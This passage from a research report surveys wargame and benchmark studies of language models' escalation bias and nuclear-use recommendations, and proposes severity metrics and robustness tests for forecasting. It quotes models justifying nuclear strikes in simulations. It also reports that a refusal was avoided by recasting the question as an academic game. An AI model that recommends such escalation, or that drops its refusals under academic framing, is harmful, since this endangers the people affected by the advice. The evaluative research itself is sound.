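Agreement here means the share of decisions on which the model picked the same action as the students. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round no model was clearly better than chance. Part of the drop may come from the mix of simulations. The wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round scores. The samples were also small, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, so a score of 0.54 has a margin of error of about 0.12.

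The models' explanations are more relevant to mirror-imaging than their scores. Whichever state they were playing, the models tended to justify their actions in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. If a model explains a Chinese or Russian decision this way, a tester should check whether its forecasts of China and Russia assume the same motives. Solopova and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the explanations, and people checked only some of the results.

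Solopova and colleagues note that agreement measures similarity, not the quality of a decision. Agreement is also weak evidence about real governments. A student group playing China had only a short presentation and some reading, and a model that agrees with the group may just share its idea of China. The national security experts in the US-China wargame are a better-qualified comparison group, but they were still not the rival. Nobody compared the model's moves in the Arctic game or the student simulations with what Moscow or Beijing decided in a real crisis, which is the comparison that the 40-case measure requires.

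## Testing for escalation bias

Escalation bias is a tendency towards harsher actions, whether in a model's choices or in its predictions. It differs from projection, in which a model attributes its own preferences to a rival and may err towards war or peace, depending on those preferences. Nearly all the published research concerns choices and recommendations, so anyone testing forecasts has to adapt the measure.

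### A severity error for forecasts

The tester first needs a severity score for each action. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built such a scale for a wargame, and it would also work for forecasts.

| Kind of action | Severity |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
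| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The gap between one level and the next doubles each time, because moving from conventional to nuclear violence is a much bigger step than moving from sanctions to shooting.

A forecast usually spreads probability over several actions, so its predicted severity is the probability-weighted average of their severities. Suppose a rival has massed troops on a border. The model assigns a probability of 0.2 to no change, 0.4 to posturing such as a large exercise, 0.1 to non-violent escalation such as an embargo, and 0.3 to an invasion. The predicted severity is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.3 × 28 = 11.2. If the rival invades, the severity error, which is predicted minus actual severity, is 11.2 − 28 = −16.8. A positive average error over many forecasts indicates escalation bias, and a negative one indicates that the model underpredicts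 severity.

The next table has three more invented cases. Its last column shows how severe an action the model chose when asked in a separate session what it would do in the rival's place.

| What the rival did | Actual severity | Predicted severity | Severity error | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invaded | 28 | 11.2 | −16.8 | 28 |
| Held an exercise | 4 | 5.2 | +1.2 | 28 |
| Imposed an embargo | 12 | 6.4 | −5.6 | 12 |
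| Offered talks | −2 | 2.4 | +4.4 | 12 |
| Average | 10.5 | 6.3 | −4.2 | 20 |

This model's own choices are 9.5 points harsher than what the rivals did, but its forecasts are 4.2 points too mild. Someone who had seen only its choices would call it hawkish and expect false alarms, but a leader who relied on its forecasts would be unprepared for the invasion.

In the nuclear tournament of *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted about equally harshly in games without a deadline, but only Gemini greatly overestimated how harshly its opponents would act. How harshly a model acts is therefore a poor guide to how harshly it predicts others will act.

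Picking cases by their outcome distorts this measure, as it does the Brier score. If the probabilities in the border forecast were right, about thirty in a hundred similar crises would end in invasion, and the errors across all hundred would cancel out. A test that used only those thirty would show an error of −16.8 in each. Grouping the results by outcome afterwards has the same effect. It is safer to group them by forecast and check whether the crises with a predicted severity of about 11 averaged about that severity.

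The result also depends on the weights. A model that moves 0.05 of its probability from "no change" to nuclear use in every crisis adds 3 points to each prediction. Missing one invasion in twenty crises, by predicting 0 when the answer was 28, would lower its average error by only 1.4 points, so the small nuclear probabilities would more than offset the missed invasion. Rivera and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other sets of weights, and a backtest should do the same. It should also compare the average probability the model gave to violent action with the share of cases in which violence followed, which requires no weights.

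### Eight invented nations

The best-known evidence of escalation bias comes from the wargame for which Rivera and colleagues designed their scale. They tested models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the wargame as a starting point.

Eight invented nations, named after colours, each had a short history and a set of goals loosely based on those of a real country. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. In each game, a single language model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation wrote out its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. Nations could also send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next day's prompt. The games started with a neutral situation, one nation's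 invasion of another, or a cyberattack, and each model played each scenario ten times. The prompt told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

The escalation score below is the total severity of a nation's actions in a day, averaged over nations and days. The last two columns give the share of all actions in the neutral games that were violent or nuclear.

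| Model | Score, neutral start | Score, after invasion | Score, after cyberattack | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

The score is misleading on its own because it rises with the number of actions as well as their severity. In the neutral games, GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4 scored more than twice as high because it took roughly three times as many actions. Rivera and colleagues judged GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 the most averse to escalation and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat the most prone to it, which the scores alone would not show. The severity error for forecasts avoids this problem because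 every forecast counts once.

Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 changed most, and its escalation score in the neutral games rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The other increases were mostly too small to rule out chance. In some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could have used to predict the jump. All the models built up their armed forces, although disarming would have improved their political stability. In one game, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack on a neighbour by saying that the neighbour had just acquired nuclear weapons.

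GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It launched about one nuclear strike for every three messages it sent, and explained one of them with "We have it! Let's use it." Although nobody would deploy this model as an adviser, its results show how much of a model's restraint comes from the last stages of training. Companies change those stages with every release, so a government can't assume that the next version of a cautious model will be cautious.

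No people played the game. Rivera and colleagues wrote that humans in similar wargames tend to be more careful, but they based this on other studies with different rules and scenarios. They suggested, but did not test, that the models absorbed a bias from international relations scholarship, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. The design may also have encouraged escalation. Several nations had conflicting goals from the outset, and the same model played all eight, so if one nation armed on the first day, the others were likely to do the same.

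### Experts against simulated teams

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with people by giving both the same crisis scenario. They recruited 107 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces and government, and divided them into 21 teams acting as advisers to the American president. In the scenario, set in 2026, a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faced a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels.

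The game had two moves. In the first, each team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the president had put the weapon on full automatic regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The team then planned a response to China, which the researchers randomly assigned to want either escalation or the status quo. In each simulated game, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then listed the team's choices. The models did not play against the experts. Each version of the experiment had 80 simulated games.

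For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them; for GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. This is a weak standard for agreement with so few human teams. If half of the 21 teams chose an action, the margin of error on that figure is about 21 percentage points either way, so a model could differ considerably from the experts and still count as a match.

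The models differed most clearly from the experts in the first move. GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets and fire by itself, and GPT-4 was more inclined to let it choose targets while a person decided when to fire. Both models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect, but Lamparth and colleagues concluded that they were readier to escalate. In the second move, the models leaned towards both increasing arms production, an escalatory step, and offering economic incentives, a conciliatory one, and showed no overall pattern.

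GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese vessels more often, by 0.17 choices per game, when the briefing included a list of presidential priorities. The priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. The increase is odd given the third priority. The model may have given the first priority far more weight than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues also varied the players' age, gender and profession, and none of these made a significant difference to the models' choices. In some games they described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", and in others as an "aggressive sociopath", but neither model's choices changed significantly in either move. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when the prompt told them to argue.

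This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to predict a particular leader. The CIA's chatbot and the personas in Snow Globe depend on the model acting differently for different characters. A model that gives the same moves to a pacifist and a sociopath would tend to over-predict the severity of cautious leaders' actions and under-predict that of reckless leaders' actions, and the two errors could cancel in the average. A tester should calculate the severity error separately for cautious and reckless leaders, classifying them only by what people knew of their records at the time. Later models may respond more to a described temperament. Guo and colleagues' simulated Kennedy did change course, but they had dictated his policy, which is a much stronger instruction than describing his temperament.

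Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams behaved consistently from one move to the next.

| Team | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |

GPT-4 resembles the experts more closely than GPT-3.5 does, although the experts' 67% has a margin of error of 19 points. All the figures are high partly because the classification counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including intelligence gathering and a purely defensive military posture. A team could hardly avoid choosing an aggressive option.

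The experts give this study a human baseline that most of the others lack. But they played the United States, and the researchers chose China's behavior at random, so although the game can show that a model is more willing than experts to use a weapon, it can't test whether either would have predicted Beijing's response.

### Advice that changes with the country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests AI models, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Specialists wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with "Actor A" and "Actor B" in place of countries. Filling in different countries produced 66,473 questions. An escalation question might describe a disputed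 border treaty and ask whether Actor A should accept it or send troops to occupy the area.

The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Qwen2 72B and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended force significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The options offered also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked escalatory when it had to choose between force and no force, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose the threat and no longer stood out. A backtest that omitted moderate actions could produce the same distortion, because a model that expected a threat would have to put its probability on either war or peace.

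The advice also varied with the country being advised. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added DeepSeek V3 to a later version of the benchmark, and it was also among the more escalatory models. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

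Nobody knows why. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate a country's type of government with its behaviour. The models could also be reflecting history, since the United States, Britain and France have all used force abroad many times since 1945. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right because its scenarios have no right answers, and some pair countries, such as France and Germany, that are unlikely to fight over a border.

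If the same leaning carried over to forecasts, it would matter a great deal to an American user, because the model would underpredict the force used by the two rivals that Washington worries about most. A tester can check for this by calculating the severity error separately for each country, since errors of +5 for American moves and −5 for Russian ones would average to zero and hide the bias.

### Nuclear threats without nuclear use

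The models in these three studies are now old, and the same two organisations have since tested newer ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation question asks what a nuclear-armed state should do and offers five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

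No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but also chose "no escalation" more than any other model, at 58%. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both of those models are Chinese, so the developers' nationality doesn't explain the difference.

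These figures look far more reassuring than those from Payne's tournament, in which at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The two measures are hard to compare, because one counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include at least one strike. The deadlines, the alarming stories or an opponent who was also escalating may explain the large remaining gap. A model's answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave after ten rounds of mutual threats.

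The country made a large difference again, but in the opposite direction to the 2025 benchmark. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model was advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear states. The two results are compatible because the earlier benchmark mostly covered conventional force, which the United States has used often, while this one covered nuclear weapons, which it has not used since 1945.

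Jensen and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias. Some states, such as Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that the researchers read in full, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An adviser should expect more nuclear threats from North Korea than from the United Kingdom. A forecaster also needs to know how many more, and the benchmark provides no baseline for the 31%. The record of actual crises provides one, because North Korea has made many nuclear threats and carried out none. Backtests should therefore score forecasts of threats and forecasts of strikes separately.

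The models' answers were also unstable. All five attempts at an escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78%, came from such mixed cases. A tester who asked once might label it a hawk or a dove by luck, so the model's own choice in the last column of the severity table should come from repeated sessions. (The researchers also added sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike, which raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 points. The next section takes up such effects of wording.)

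The five options may have left out answers the models would have given without a list. In a smaller test, the researchers added "None of the above", and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers, they mostly proposed combinations of the listed options, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. Two of the researchers could usually match these proposals to a listed option.

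Jensen and colleagues also treat the five options as three tiers, with no escalation at the bottom, the two conventional options in the middle and the two nuclear ones at the top. Within either of the upper tiers, they don't claim that using force is more severe than threatening it. Most people would rank a border raid that kills soldiers above a leader's speech about nuclear weapons, but the speech ranks higher on a tiered scale. A tester who averages severities should therefore calculate the severity error with the disputed actions in both orders and report both results.

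The benchmark has no human answers or correct answers to compare with the models' answers. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced it on 3 December, warns readers against using the results to rank models for nuclear advice. The scenarios began, at least in part, as descriptions of real crises in the scholarly literature, and the writers then removed identifying details. If they had kept a private record of which crisis each scenario came from, they could have compared the models' answers with what the government in question did. This would have provided a human comparison, although it would have tested the models' choices rather than their forecasts, and the models might have recognised the cases.

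### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026) is closer to a real dispute. It simulates the American campaign to acquire Greenland. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of a game's five rounds, every player chooses one of eight actions. Four count as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and a threat to leave an alliance. The other four are a bilateral offer, an appeal to institutions, an appeal to values, and a concession. Players cannot use force, so the game cannot show whether a model would start a war.

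The players escalated in 10.7% of their actions when the prompt described the dispute plainly, in 28.6% when it presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and in 10.9% when it stressed Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models moved in the same direction under the takeover prompt, but by very different amounts. On an index that combines escalation, broken commitments and violated norms, Claude Opus 4.7 rose by 0.015 and Kimi K2.6 by 0.183. Escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1% when Russia was disruptive, although the researchers had expected this to make the other players more aggressive.

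These percentages may be wrong, because not every answer in the data came from a language model. When the researchers checked their 3,615 recorded games, they found that 1,160 came from a "mock adapter", which returns invented answers so that programmers can test the software without paying for a model. They were uncertain about another 270. They could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games were real, so the paper bases its main conclusions on the English games. But 317 of the 2,572 English games were also mock, and the main analysis includes them, as its total of 77,137 actions shows. Mock answers make up about an eighth of the evidence for the 10.7% and the 28.6%. The effect of the takeover prompt is large and may well remain without them, but the researchers would need to repeat the analysis on the 2,185 confirmed games to show it.

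The problem is worse for the paper's most surprising claim, that three of the models found a way for the United States to acquire Greenland without coercion. This happened in 58 games, 49 of them in Danish or Chinese.

The paper's comparison with the International Crisis Behavior dataset would have been its most valuable part for a backtest, because the dataset records what governments did. But the paper describes the comparison in two sentences, reports no figures, and acknowledges that no humans played the same game.

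Even with figures, such a comparison would be difficult. The dataset includes only crises, in which leaders already thought war was likely, while a Greenland game can stay calm for five rounds. The dataset also has one entry for each state in a crisis, coded by the state's main response, whereas the game records an action in every round. A player that made one military threat and four offers would have an escalation rate of 20%, but a state that did the same might appear in the dataset as one that threatened force. A fair comparison would code each game like a crisis, by each player's most severe action, and would leave out games in which no player felt threatened.

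### What newer models do

Results for recent models are mixed. The models Payne tested crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game, while experts found that ChatGPT, playing Russia, was more cautious than the real Russia. The models in the nuclear benchmark almost never recommended a strike but often recommended a threat. In the Greenland game, a prompt suggesting a takeover sharply raised the share of escalatory actions, but they remained a minority. The early finding that language models escalate was right about some 2023 models in one game, but it describes current models poorly.

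Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. In the Greenland game's English sample, the most escalatory model escalated almost four times as often as the least. But the type of exercise seems to matter at least as much, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike in the same benchmark. Companies have released newer models since these tests. A government that wants to know whether its adviser is biased has to test the version it would use, in an exercise that resembles the work it would do.

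### From choices to forecasts

None of these studies can show whether a model forecasts too much escalation. They record what a model does when it plays a state, or what it recommends to one. The models in the benchmarks didn't have to predict a rival's next move. Payne did ask models for such predictions, but the rival was another model. The two CSIS benchmarks have no correct answers, and the human experts in the Taiwan game provide only a comparison, since their choices might have been mistakes. Rivera's nations are fictional, so there are no historical records of their governments' plans to check a forecast against.

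In a narrow sense, this research is irrelevant to adversary forecasting. A model that recommends threats might still predict a rival's moves accurately, just as an aggressive general can be an excellent judge of the enemy. An analyst who only wants probabilities could reasonably ignore the model's policy recommendations.

A model used for forecasting should still be tested for escalation bias, because advisers rarely supply only probabilities. A leader who asks a model what Moscow will do is likely to ask it next what Washington should do. Even if nobody asks, the model has to choose which of the rival's options to discuss and which responses from its own side to assume. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* argues that models that lean towards escalation could skew policy analysis towards aggressive responses and raise the risk of miscalculation. Rivera and colleagues add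 that officials who come to depend on an adviser may carry out its suggestions with little thought, which would leave the model making the decision in practice.

This reply is persuasive, but the harm a bias does depends on how it combines with the model's forecasts. Jensen and Atalan, in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, list two dangers, that a model may misjudge an adversary's intent and that it may recommend coercion with unwarranted confidence. The worst case is a model with both faults that also predicts mild behavior from rivals, like the one in the severity table. It would recommend a threat and then predict that the other side would back down, so a leader who checked the advice against the forecast would find that they agreed.

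A tester can look for this combination by asking the model three questions about the same packet, each in a separate session: what its own government should do, what the rival will do if the government takes that action, and what the rival will do if the government takes a milder one. A model that expects the rival to give way to every harsh action it recommends deserves suspicion, particularly since threats rarely made the opponent back down in Payne's games. However, the tester can score only the forecast for the action the government actually took.

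## Checking that a result survives changes of wording, language and role

A severity error of +4 could come from the model, the instructions, the list of actions, the language or the set of packets used in the test. In the nuclear benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, for example, adding sentences about an existential threat and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and GLM but made no significant difference for the other five models.

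Repeating one prompt many times does not show whether a result survives a change of wording. *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 study of models that pick out important genes from a table, found that some models gave nearly the same list every time for the same prompt, but a very different list when the researchers changed a few words.

### Asking the same question again

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, studied how much a model's advice varies when nothing important in the question changes. They reused the Taiwan Strait scenario in which Lamparth and colleagues had compared models with experts, but removed the list of actions and had five models each write a paragraph of advice to the American president.

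The researchers used a program called BERTScore to rate how similar each pair of paragraphs was in meaning, then subtracted the rating from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores in between, they altered a collection of ordinary answers. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

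Each model answered the same question 20 times at the default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. All five models' answers varied much more than rephrasing alone would explain, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with an inconsistency score of 0.73, one advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences to the fleet.

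Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the briefing with the same content in different words. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, so that any differences would come from the wording. The answers varied about as much as they had with the original wording at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than at the default of 1. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that equivalent prompts can produce more variation than randomness does, but this holds only for a further test in which they also changed the crisis, the adviser's role and the country being advised. A good adviser should say different things about Ukraine and Cyprus, so that test is weak evidence of unreliability.

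The score also measures differences between texts, so it can exaggerate differences in the advice. One pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored exactly 0.25, although both answers recommended expressing regret for the deaths, proposing talks and keeping the navy where it was. The answer format also affects consistency. When the models ranked 19 fixed actions instead of writing a paragraph, GPT-4 went from the least consistent of the five to one of the most consistent.

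### Prompts that lower the score

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation without retraining a model. They reran the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral 7B, and played ten games under each condition.

| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
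| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Added request to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The original prompt was about 1,800 words long, and each addition was fewer than 50. When the prompt included a request to consider de-escalation, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

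Their result also weakens the case for treating an escalation score as a fixed trait of a model, since 50 words can more than halve it. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their goals, so it is unknown whether the calmer play was better. A nation that gave way on everything would have scored very well. The nations still escalated over the two weeks, reaching an average of 6.5 on the last day with the de-escalation request, against 11.1 without it.

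Temperature matters for any test that uses severity weights. At a low temperature a model mostly produces its most probable choices, so rare, harsh actions probably disappear first. Those actions carry large weights, so losing a few can lower the average severity a good deal.

### The same game in another language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests models on the same game in four languages. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. It chooses only Alpha's last move, after nine rounds have already happened, and launching always guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect the model "to WIN" and never mentions civilians or ethics. Nine models played three situations in each language, 30 times each. The table shows how often some of the models launched.

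| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tied | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tied | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

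The Claude models and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese, but other languages sometimes had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched at least 83% of the time in every situation and language, which left little room to see an effect of language.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in while Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning had a larger effect than the language of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so an odd translation might explain part of the main result, but not the difference between the two conditions with an English prompt.

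The seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. The framing of the task was just as important. Several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The direct question alone would have produced a refusal from Sonnet, which launched in nearly every tied game under the academic framing.

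### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory varied their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

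League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but they ran only a few games of each version and say this cannot settle the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas those in *AI Arms and Influence* chose from a menu. Either the objectives or the way players chose moves could therefore explain why their first two versions escalated less than Payne's.

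Touchent's results suggest that an instruction to win does not fully explain why models launch. Every model received that instruction, but when the test was in English and Alpha was winning, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Something about the models must account for the difference.

One possible explanation for models' escalation is their training text. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar cause. In an interview reported by The Decoder, one of them, Jacquelyn Schneider,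 said, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," referring to a famously aggressive American general. This explanation is plausible but nearly untested. Touchent's language effect fits it, since a model reasoning in Japanese presumably draws on different writing about nuclear weapons, but that is also a guess, because outsiders cannot inspect the training text.

There is better evidence that the design of a scenario matters. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), AI players chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. The best outcome for a player was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 80 games of each version.

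| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, told that the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, able to exchange messages | 42.5% |

No version could last more than ten rounds, so the game isolates the effect of knowing the deadline, which Payne's tournament could not do. But the game is very simple, and its rules make attacking in the last round the better choice whatever the opponent does. The 100% figure may therefore reflect sound reasoning about the rules more than a preference for war.

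Safety training is the remaining possible explanation. GPT-4-Base, which had none, often launched nuclear strikes, which suggests that the training restrains models. Payne treats it as a threshold that enough pressure can overcome, which would fit how GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games but became aggressive near deadlines. But Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral 7B partly because it had little safety training, and expected it to escalate faster than Rivera's models. Its escalation score was 6.37, below the 9.8 that the safety-trained GPT-4 had scored in the same scenario. The comparison is rough, since the two models may have taken different numbers of actions.

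The table sets out experiments that would help to separate the four explanations.

| Explanation | What to change, with everything else fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train an open model further on accounts of crises that ended quietly | Escalation falls even in scenarios unlike those accounts |
| Scenario design | The deadline, the number of players, or a menu instead of free moves | Escalation rises and falls with the design in most models |
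| Instruction to win | A goal set by the game or by the player | Escalation is common only when the game sets the goal |
| Safety training | The same model before and after its safety training, in calm and desperate scenarios | The two versions differ in calm scenarios and converge in desperate ones |

League and Dawson propose to test the menu and the goal together, using a few hundred games with a single version of one model. That would show whether either matters, but it could not separate the effects of training text and safety training, because both would stay the same. The explanations may also work in combination, since a model could learn coercive strategies from its training text and use them only when told to win.

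### A robustness procedure for a backtest

These experiments also measured choices and recommendations rather than forecasts, which may be steadier. On prediction-market questions, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models' probabilities remained about as well calibrated when the prompt changed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried many prompts on 100 questions from ForecastBench and found that most barely changed accuracy. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual forecasts move a long way in both directions. Neither paper used questions drawn from the archives of a crisis, so a tester still has to check whether changing the prompt changes the forecasts there.

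Testers should fix the model version first. Touchent ran every experiment on a single day, 1 March 2026, and warns that companies can change a model without notice. Storing a copy on the tester's own computers avoids this, but League and Dawson point out that it rules out the most advanced commercial models, which may be the ones governments use. Testers who rely on a commercial model should record its exact identifier, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the dates, and repeat the test when the version changes.

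The tester then needs several wordings. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) shows a good way to do this in a study of how small models respond to pressure over factual questions. Two people each wrote six versions of the pressure, and the researchers fixed all twelve before any model had answered. Three models gave way less often under the new versions than under the original script, by 13, 22 and 29 points on average. In one model, individual versions ranged from 22 points below the original to 8 points above it. If the study had used only the original, all three models would have seemed to give way more easily than they usually did.

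In a backtest, the tester can freely reword the instructions and the question as long as the resolution rule stays the same. Paraphrasing the historical documents is riskier, because turning McCone's "quite possible" into "likely" changes the evidence. It is safer to vary only the documents' order and headings. When the model chooses from a list, the tester should also vary the order of the options. Jensen and colleagues found little position bias in their escalation questions, but on arms control questions with two options, Llama picked the second 65% of the time.

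Swapping roles means asking for the same forecast on behalf of different governments. Given the same packet, the model's probability that Egyptian troops will cross the Suez Canal by 31 October 1973 should be the same whether it is advising Israel, the United States or a neutral country. If the probability rises whenever the model advises Israel, the role is affecting the forecast. Replacing Egypt with another country, by contrast, changes the question, so the answer may reasonably change too.

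The rival's own language is the natural choice for the second language. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues finding that when models are asked in the language of a country with tight control of the press, they give answers more favourable to that country's government. A Russian prompt might therefore make Moscow's intentions look milder. The translator should not be the tested model and should not know how the crisis ended. Following Touchent, the tester should vary the language of the packet and the language of the reasoning separately.

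Testing twelve wordings, three roles and two packet languages, with five runs of each combination, produces 360 answers per question, or 14,400 for 40 questions. That is less than a twentieth of the number Jensen and colleagues collected.

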